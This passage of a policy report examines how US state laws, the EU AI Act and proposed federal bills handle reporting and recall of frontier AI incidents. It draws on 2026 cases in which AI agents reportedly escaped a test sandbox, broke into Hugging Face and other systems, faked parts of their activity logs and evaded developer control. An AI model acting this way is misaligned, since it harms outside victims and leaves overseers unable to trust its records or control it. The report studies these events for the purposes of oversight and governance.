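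The agents had gotten around the restrictions on OpenAI's test and tried to pass it with stolen answers, which could count as deceiving the developer. They could also have been using any available means to solve the task, without hiding anything. Later evidence makes deception more likely. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported in September that, according to METR's review, the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

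The next condition excludes only deception during a test designed to elicit deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, so Arnold and Llerena consider this condition arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. On that reading, almost nothing a model did during a safety test would ever be reportable.

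The hardest condition to meet is that the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack and evaded their developer's control, two of the behaviors in the definition of catastrophic risk. But the law also requires the deception to show a greater danger of mass death or billion-dollar damage. Arnold and Llerena point out that better hacking skills make an agent's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI models. It is hard to say how much a single break-in with limited damage demonstrates about that danger.

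Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR and Redwood Research had not yet published their findings, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs. Mission Local also reports that SB 53 did not cover the takeover of the German wiki.

A report to California would have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, so the 15-day reporting period would have ended on 4 August, two weeks after the company told the public. A report about the wiki would have been more useful, since outsiders had to expose that episode.

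### Facts that only an investigation can supply

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the deception category requires a company to know too much before it has to report. They write, "The purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information". With the faked logs, for example, OpenAI held the records, but METR did not receive a fuller set of transcripts until 15 and 16 August, after California's deadline would have passed. A company can also avoid reporting by leaving such records unexamined.

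The reasonable-belief standard in New York and Illinois only partly solves this. It lowers the certainty a developer needs, but the developer must still have grounds to believe that its model deceived it and that the deception shows greater catastrophic risk. Reporting under NHTSA's crash-reporting order depends on much simpler facts, such as whether there was a collision and whether the driving system was on shortly before it. A company can usually establish them within days, even if it disputes who was at fault.

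Arnold and Llerena would keep deception and loss of control as grounds for a report but require neither. They would also cover events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly have met these criteria. But the criteria are not always clearer than the present ones, because a company would still have to judge what counts as unexpected.

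### The case for a narrow trigger

A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the limited scope, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. There is also a practical reason for a limited scope, which is that regulators may lack the staff to review more reports. New York's oversight office got its first full-time employee only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*), a little over three months before reports could start to arrive. NHTSA's defects office had far more staff in 2015 and still could not keep up with its early-warning data.

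A broad duty could also produce many reports of little value. METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and a state office that received a report of every attempt might miss the serious ones. California's legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

The argument about the burden of reporting is the weakest of these, since a report needs only a few sentences and the laws cover only companies that train very large models. Arnold and Llerena reasonably suggest that a wide trigger suits short reports like these, and that states could keep narrow triggers for more demanding disclosures. During an emergency, a company could send a simple notice first and a full account later. The concern about small offices is more serious, but there are far fewer frontier developers than companies that send NHTSA early-warning data.

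Because almost no incidents meet the reporting trigger, a lack of reports is also hard to interpret. It could mean that nothing reportable happened or that companies withheld reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, had predicted that enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

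Support for a wider reporting duty has grown since the break-in. Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was still strong, but by September he believed that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, have called for SB 53 to be strengthened. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, calls SB 53 a critical first step but recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It expects such incidents to become more frequent and more consequential, and it counts how the state sorts incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's practice for years. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which must file them.

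New York can widen its rules most easily, because the RAISE Act lets the new office consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements to provide information after an incident. California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but SB 53 does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

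### Who can read the reports

All three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California's legislature reasoned that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. This is a good reason to withhold details of an unfixed software flaw, but a weaker one for withholding the whole report years later. NHTSA, by comparison, publishes crash reports with parts redacted.

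The states will instead produce yearly summaries without company names. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027. That summary should be the first official indication of what companies reported in the law's first year.

State offices may share incident reports with other parts of government. New York may also share companies' summaries of risk from internal use of their models, but the California and Illinois sharing provisions don't mention those summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because internal use is most likely to produce information relevant to national security. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already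 use.

California's reporting portal, described on Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, accepts reports from the public as well as from developers. Cal OES must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. Victims who can't tell that an AI model was involved, like the German wiki's moderator, would have no reason to use the portal.

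### Fines, audits and employees

Only the state attorneys general can sue for the fines. A large developer that failed to report one incident in all three states would face at most $3 million in fines in total for a first violation, or 0.6 percent of yearly revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. The maximum under NHTSA's crash-reporting order is about $139 million for a related series of violations. New York is preparing to enforce its law. Its oversight office opened an online portal on 10 November for developers to register, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

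Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and give it access to all the materials it reasonably needs. However, the audit covers the law's section on safety frameworks and risk disclosures, not its separate section on incident reports. An auditor would check whether a company follows its own process for identifying incidents, but would not have to look for incidents that the company had left out of its reports, as Honda did with deaths and injuries.

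Employees may be the best source of information about unreported incidents. California and Illinois forbid developers to silence or punish staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

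California gives employees somewhat more help in court. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. But the special protection depends on the employee's job, so an engineer who happens to notice agents exchanging messages might have to rely on general whistleblower law instead. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, although the state's attorney general has invited AI workers to report dangerous practices anonymously, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

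### Reports without recalls

None of the three laws provides for a recall. They do not authorize the office that receives a report to order a developer to repair, suspend or withdraw a model, nor do they require the developer to notify users or victims. A developer could therefore report a dangerous model to California, keep running it and not tell its customers, without breaking the reporting rules. Even the 1966 vehicle law, which left owners to pay for repairs, required manufacturers to notify them of defects by mail.

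New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers matters such as ownership and contact details, not safety, and the penalty for not filing one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. Governor Hochul said in September that New York could also require safeguards such as a kill switch, which California's SB 1047 would have required.

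## Reporting, withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

Unlike the three American state laws, the EU AI Act lets public authorities take a dangerous AI product off the market. It has two sets of rules on reporting and recall. One covers *high-risk AI systems*, which are used for sensitive tasks such as screening job applicants or as safety parts in products such as medical devices. The other covers *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the most capable of the models that can do many kinds of work. The Act presumes that a model is in the second group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws.

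| | High-risk systems | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | The national market surveillance authority where the incident happened | The AI Office, part of the European Commission, and national authorities as appropriate |
| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Who can require a withdrawal or recall | The national authority | The Commission |
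| Start of the duties | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

AI agents will often fall under the second set of rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems but not necessarily as high-risk ones. The developers of the models they run on may still have systemic-risk duties.

Both sets of rules require reports of a *serious incident*, which the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes as a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The word "indirectly" widens the definition considerably. If a program misses a tumor on a scan and a doctor sends the patient home because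 of it, the program has indirectly led to the resulting harm, even though the doctor made the decision.

### Duties for high-risk systems

Article 20 requires a provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, to act immediately to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system if it has "reason to consider" that the system breaks the Act's rules. This duty applies even if the provider has not concluded that the system breaks them. The provider must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organizations using the system. *Withdrawal* means stopping further supply. *Recall* means getting the system back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it.

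Under Article 79, a national authority can evaluate a system that it suspects of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days, and can ban or restrict it if the company does too little. Under Article 82, the authority can also demand action on a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous.

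Article 73 also requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting* says the report is due at the latest within 2 days for widespread infringements and very severe incidents, including disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. A provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. But a company that sincerely blames its customers, as Firestone did, could still argue that its product did not cause the incident and that it therefore has nothing to report.

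The provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is awkward for hosted software, which a company can replace in minutes and often should. The company would have to take the faulty version out of service but keep an exact copy, with its settings and logs, for investigators.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the reporting duty is meant to create an "early warning system" for harmful patterns. These reports come later than American car makers' early-warning reports, because one of the four serious outcomes must happen first.

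The Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025, according to the consultancy RSM. Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticized the draft for focusing on single failures by single agents. The events at OpenAI a few months later support this criticism, because a form designed for one malfunction is poorly suited to reporting an incident in which roughly 1,200 agents shared tips on a message board. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic article, finds the Act vague about how serious an incident must be to require notification.

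The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Self-driving cars will remain largely outside these rules because the Act leaves them to the EU's law on vehicle approval.

### Duties for the most capable models

Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. "Without undue delay" is about as vague as the "reasonable time" that American law gave Ford. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, supplies actual numbers:

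| What the model's involvement led to | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. For the Hugging Face break-in, the five days would have ended on 25 July, ten days before California's deadline if that law had applied. The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

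A report under the Code should describe the chain of events, the harm, the root cause and the company's response. Ford left the history out of its 1978 defect report, which would be harder for a company that signed the Code. The Commission has published a reporting template. According to act legal, filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure company lawyers, but it doesn't stop an injured person who obtains the report from relying on the facts in it.

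The Code covers near misses, which the Act does not mention. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, explains that companies should consider them when identifying risks and when deciding whether their safety framework still works. A company may therefore have to track a near miss without having to report it as an incident. The Code also suggests monitoring public forums and software repositories for signs of how people use a model. Hennis points out that such monitoring could have found the agents' posts on the German wiki.

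Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 it can then ask the developer to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may hold talks first, and if the developer promises fixes, the Commission can make them binding.

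A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* gives the same maximum for failing to report incidents involving high-risk systems. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, 3 percent is €600 million, compared with a combined $3 million for a first violation under the three American state laws.

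The Commission has few people to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the AI Office has the legal powers but needs political backing, money and technical expertise.

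### Were the 2026 incidents serious?

None of the known break-ins by AI agents killed anyone, so the answer depends mostly on damage to property and on whether a cyberattack is enough by itself. The table covers three cases involving OpenAI. The first involved RubyGems, a registry from which programmers download shared code.

| Case in 2026 | Best argument that it was serious | Formal report to the AI Office |
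|---|---|---|
| RubyGems, May | Four-day freeze on new accounts, more than 500 malicious files removed | No, as of 18 September |
| German wiki, May to July | Thousands of unwanted posts for a moderator to delete | Accounts conflict |
| Hugging Face, July | Intrusion into a company's systems | Yes |

The RubyGems figures come from the organization that runs the site, as reported in The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI says its agents used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. Even if the agents caused the whole freeze, it ended after four days, so it was not an "irreversible" disruption. The cost of the cleanup might count as harm to property, but the definition gives no amount at which such harm becomes serious.

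Independent researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the RubyGems case. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the company had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly, since it had reported only the worst of its known incidents. Soares says the Act required a report, but Euractiv is more cautious and notes that the law's threshold for reporting is unclear.

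The accounts of the wiki case contradict each other. Fortune and Hennis both wrote that the Commission had received a report about it, and Hennis added that the Commission would not say under which article. Euractiv wrote ten days later that OpenAI had not reported the case. OpenAI may have told officials informally, or journalists may have misunderstood a comment about a different report. The AI Office doesn't publish the reports, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

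Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach but may not require reports of future incidents. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, are less sure that OpenAI had to report even the Hugging Face breach, because it arguably led to none of the four outcomes. They add that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. OpenAI had also signed the Code, whose five-day category fits the breach well. A developer that hasn't signed the Code, or whose agents cause trouble without breaking into anything, would have a stronger case for not reporting.

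Article 55 does not require a developer to tell the victims of an incident. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologized. If OpenAI had promptly reported the breach to the AI Office, the Australian government would not have learned of it from that report unless the Office had passed it on.

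### The exemption for research and testing

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models that are not yet on the market from the Act, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The news service MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes a supposedly closed test and affects real systems.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting duty because of this exemption. But the exemption applies only before a model reaches the market, and the European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI Broke into Hugging Face* points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. This is a strong argument against applying the exemption to the Hugging Face breach. The argument would not cover a future incident in which every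 model was an unreleased prototype, as the other model in this case was.

The Commission told Soares that developers must manage a model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which would cover a model that has never been released. Andrš (2026) also argues, in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, that models a company never releases may fall under the Act. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no consensus on this. He thinks the Act is hard to apply to a model still in testing because it is product legislation built around the moment when something goes on the market.

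Oddly, under the narrow reading, a company would lose the exemption if it deliberately tested its agents on real websites, but keep it if the agents reached the same websites because its sandbox failed. Researchers need freedom to run experiments that go wrong inside the lab, but that is a weak reason to exempt experiments that reach outside it.

### The Commission's inquiries

By early December 2026 the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic but had not opened formal proceedings against either. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as already investigating both companies, but a request for information is an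 earlier and milder step than a formal case.

The Commission's questions go well beyond the two best-known break-ins. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents is the most useful for finding unreported cases, because a company has to search its records to answer it, regardless of which incidents it considers serious.

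On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission relies on that failure, it could fine a company without deciding whether any of the break-ins was a serious incident, and developers would still not know exactly what they have to report.

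### Withdrawing a hosted model

A company withdraws a model that runs on the company's own servers by no longer offering it to new customers. To recall the model, it must also cut off existing customers, including those who reach the model through other cloud providers. Businesses that have built products on the model need a replacement and time to test it, because even a better model may behave differently. Going back to an earlier version is usually quicker, but it brings back any faults the newer version fixed.

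In April 2025, OpenAI voluntarily withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model excessively flattering and too ready to agree with users, even when they expressed harmful ideas.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update |
| 27 April | It changes the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| 28 April | It starts restoring the previous version, which takes about a day |
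| 29 April and 2 May | It publishes explanations |

OpenAI took about four days to go from a finished release to a nearly complete recall, while Pinto owners waited three months for the first repairs.

OpenAI had some warning of the problem. It later wrote that its automated tests and user trials had looked good, but some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. It released the update anyway, partly because it had no specific test for flattery. Ford's recall office made a similar mistake with its reports of burned Pintos. The similarity is limited, though, because OpenAI acted within days of seeing the problem in use, and did so more than three months before the Act's duties on general-purpose models began.

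Users may object when a model is withdrawn. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days after many complained. The removal was a product decision rather than a safety recall, but a regulator that ordered a popular model offline could expect similar complaints.

A recall would also have been a poor remedy for the break-ins of 2026. The agents were working for OpenAI and Anthropic, not for customers, and the companies could have kept running the same models internally after taking them off sale in Europe. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer could also say it had shut a model down and switched to another. Pandit suggests that regulators could restrict models' internet access until the company solves the problem. That would deal more directly with agents that escape from tests.

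### Why published weights cannot be called back

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. The developer can delete its own download page and ask hosting sites to do the same, which is enough for a withdrawal in the Act's sense. It can't recall the copies, because they run on other people's computers without contacting the developer, which usually has no complete list of who has them. People also make altered versions and share them under new names. Volkswagen had a milder version of this problem in 1972, when it could not trace most owners of its cars, though it did not have to deal with copies.

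A developer can quickly lose control of a model's weights. Meta, Facebook's parent company, began sharing the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers in late February 2023, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta had some copies taken down, but others kept circulating.

After releasing open weights, a developer can still warn the public, publish a corrected version and explain how to limit the danger. These steps help users who want a safe model, but they do little about people who downloaded the old version for its dangerous capabilities, since those people can ignore the warning and may already have trained away the safeguards. Most of the protection for open weights therefore has to come from testing before release. Reports of later incidents can help more with the next model than with the one already published.

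### A check of 480 past incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs that companies had monitored, reported and withdrawn AI systems that failed. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and narrowed them to 480 by keeping cases from 2020 to 2026 and removing scams, misinformation and other less relevant cases. They then scored each case against the AI Act, the EU's data-protection law and a voluntary American risk framework, using automated searches of the incident reports and related data.

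| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after release | 77.1% |
| No evidence of a serious-incident report, where that duty was relevant | 82.9% |
| Some form of recall, suspension or removal | 57.5% |
| First detected by the company's own monitoring | 5.0% |

These figures do not show that companies broke the law. The AI Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply when any of these incidents happened, and a confidential report to a regulator might never appear in a news story. Companies also have little reason to publicize faults they find and fix themselves, so the database probably misses many of them.

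Mumtaz and colleagues' main comparison is between incidents that companies found themselves and those that outsiders found. By their scoring, monitoring at least partly met the AI Act's rule in 87.5 percent of the incidents that companies found, compared with 5.3 percent of those that outsiders found. They warn that companies found only 24 of the incidents, and that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. The scoring also counted the way an incident came to light as evidence of monitoring, so part of the gap results from the method itself.

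Companies took the system out of use in more than half of the cases, although no AI law forced them to. According to Mumtaz and colleagues, they typically acted after the harm and under outside pressure, as Ford did with the Pinto's fuel tank.

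## Proposals for a wider duty to report AI failures

The best-known AI agent incidents of 2026 fell below California's reporting threshold or were borderline under the EU's. Since July, members of Congress, the White House and outside researchers have proposed duties that would begin earlier and cover more events. Most of these proposals would have developers report some failures that hurt nobody. They differ much more over who should receive the reports and what the government could do with them.

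### The bills in Congress

None of the federal bills had become law by early December 2026. The most detailed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the week OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) keeps the state laws' four kinds of critical safety incident but drops the injury requirement for stolen model weights and loss of control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four kinds now require no harm.

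A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident after learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened. An earlier draft allowed 15 days. The shorter deadline could have mattered on 5 July, when OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but if this counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The report would have given an official a reason to ask why OpenAI had resumed the test on 7 July, though it would not have stopped the test.

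According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that official would be a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would also make the rules and license private reviewers. The bill's reporting section lets the Under Secretary require more detail in reports but gives no power to search a company's records after an incident. The bill relies on private reviewers instead. A developer that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and taken in more than $50 million, would need a yearly audit. The very largest developers would also need continuous review by a licensed organization with access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, that organization would send its findings to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not soften them first.

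The fine for a reporting violation is up to $1 million. Each day counts as a new violation, and the section sets no cap on the total. A company that withheld a report for 139 days could owe as much as the maximum under NHTSA's crash-reporting order.

The government's power to stop a model is much narrower than the duty to report. According to BillTrack50, the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same threshold for this as the state laws, more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly not have qualified. A fault like the Pinto's would not qualify either, because it killed a few people at a time in separate crashes.

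ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and would override state safeguards. Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place but set no binding federal safety standards.

A narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, deals mainly with reporting. Introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, it would require developers to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Commerce would decide which models to cover and would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about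 the most serious cases. PYMNTS says the reportable events include attempts by a model to evade human oversight. A developer might therefore have to report an attempt that its safeguards had blocked.

Moran also sponsors a separate bill, with the Democrat Ted Lieu, that would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026)). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).

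The SAFE AI Act would probably give the government the most direct view of what companies are doing. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline on 19 November. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Transformer reports that government evaluators would work inside AI companies. They might have heard about OpenAI's first security alert without waiting for a report. But the sponsors are still writing the bill and have not settled the trigger or deadline for reporting, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

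Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. According to Transformer, the bill would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would therefore have the most influence before the public can use a model. They might have less influence over a research prototype that a company never intends to release, like one of the two models in the Hugging Face break-in.

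Anthropic had also been circulating a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that under this draft the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A judge would be a useful check on officials who acted on weak evidence or for political reasons, but the government would need proof before it could act, and much of that proof would be in the developer's files.

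### The White House and the federal practices

In October, a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose unauthorized agent behavior immediately. At its first formal meeting a few days later, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for developers to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. A day later, the National Security Agency (NSA), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a set of voluntary practices. Hoefer (2026) describes the reporting process and these practices in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

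The practices cover the training and testing of advanced agents. They use the term *control incident* for a case where an agent does something serious that nobody told it to do, and in doing so breaks or weakens the limits its operator placed on the task or the safeguards that let people oversee it. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the developer, but generally excludes attacks in which an outsider manipulates the agent. A *control near miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

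This definition fits the 2026 incidents far better than the state laws do. The agents that took over OpenAI's software store had caused a control incident before they reached Hugging Face. The German wiki would probably count too, whether OpenAI considered it a security problem or a research finding. Under the practices, developers should also preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting.

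The practices set up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies, but using them is voluntary, and the practices can't make a company notice what its agents have done. According to Hoefer, one of Anthropic's models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and contacted the police in early October. Under a rule that counts 72 hours from the developer's discovery, more than two months could pass before the deadline began to run. A shorter deadline would not reduce that delay, but a duty to monitor agents that can reach real websites might.

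### What researchers would add

In September, GovAI, an AI governance research group, drew lessons from the same incidents. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* makes seven recommendations, each addressing a problem that appeared in 2026.

| Recommendation | Problem in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The Hugging Face break-in fell below California's threshold |
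| Cover training, testing and internal use | The EU's research exemption may cover agents that escape from a test |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases | OpenAI decided what its outside reviewers could examine |
| Make it easier to trace agents to their operators | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | METR's first set of records was incomplete |
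| Try out safe harbor for early, candid reports | A full account can become evidence against the company |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Anthropic's agents filed 19 visa forms after the company had admitted similar failures |

A way to trace agents would help victims most, because a website's owner could then complain to the right company. But it would have to work without the agents' cooperation. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs, so labels that agents attach to themselves would be unreliable when tracing is most needed.

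*Safe harbor* means protection from some penalties for a company that reports promptly and honestly. It is the hardest of the seven to combine with the others, because a government that wants to learn from failures often also wants to punish them. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pesticides. They list seven choices that the designer of a reporting system must make:

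- whether its goal is safety learning or accountability;
- who sends and receives reports;
- whether it covers safety, rights or security;
- how close to harm an event must come;
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- who can learn the reporter's identity;
- what happens after a report arrives.

The first choice is whether the reporting system is meant for learning or accountability, and it affects most of the others. Learning requires many frank reports, including reports of mistakes that did no damage, and fines would discourage people from sending them. A system meant for accountability needs reports that companies would rather not make, so it must have penalties and a way for outsiders to complain. Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both, and suggest that governments may need separate ones.

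The United States may be moving toward such a split without planning it. The FRONTIER Act would punish developers for failing to report, while the federal practices invite voluntary reports. The two would stay separate only if developers trusted that a frank account sent to NIST would not reach a prosecutor. The Super Intelligence Force, however, has paired its demand for disclosure with a demand for cooperation with law enforcement.

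Wei and Heim also argue for collecting reports from many kinds of people, since each may see a different part of an incident. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, then designed a reporting form for outsiders. They found that someone who discovers a flaw affecting several companies' models may have to fill in a separate form for each company. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports.

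FLARE-AI has six required fields, and the first answers determine which further questions appear. One submission can go to several developers, security organizations and incident databases. The form accepts hazards as well as harm, so it covers near misses that outsiders notice. But the moderator of the German wiki could not have learned from it that the spam came from AI agents, and it gives outsiders no access to failures inside a company. Its early sorting questions should speed up the handling of reports, but they could also scatter reports of one problem across categories. General Motors filed accounts of one faulty switch under several headings, so the written description will still matter more than the category.

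### Would developers test less?

The most serious objection to a wider duty is that it would penalize companies for testing their systems. If a bad test result leads to a report, publicity and perhaps a lawsuit, the simplest way for a company to avoid all three is not to run the test.

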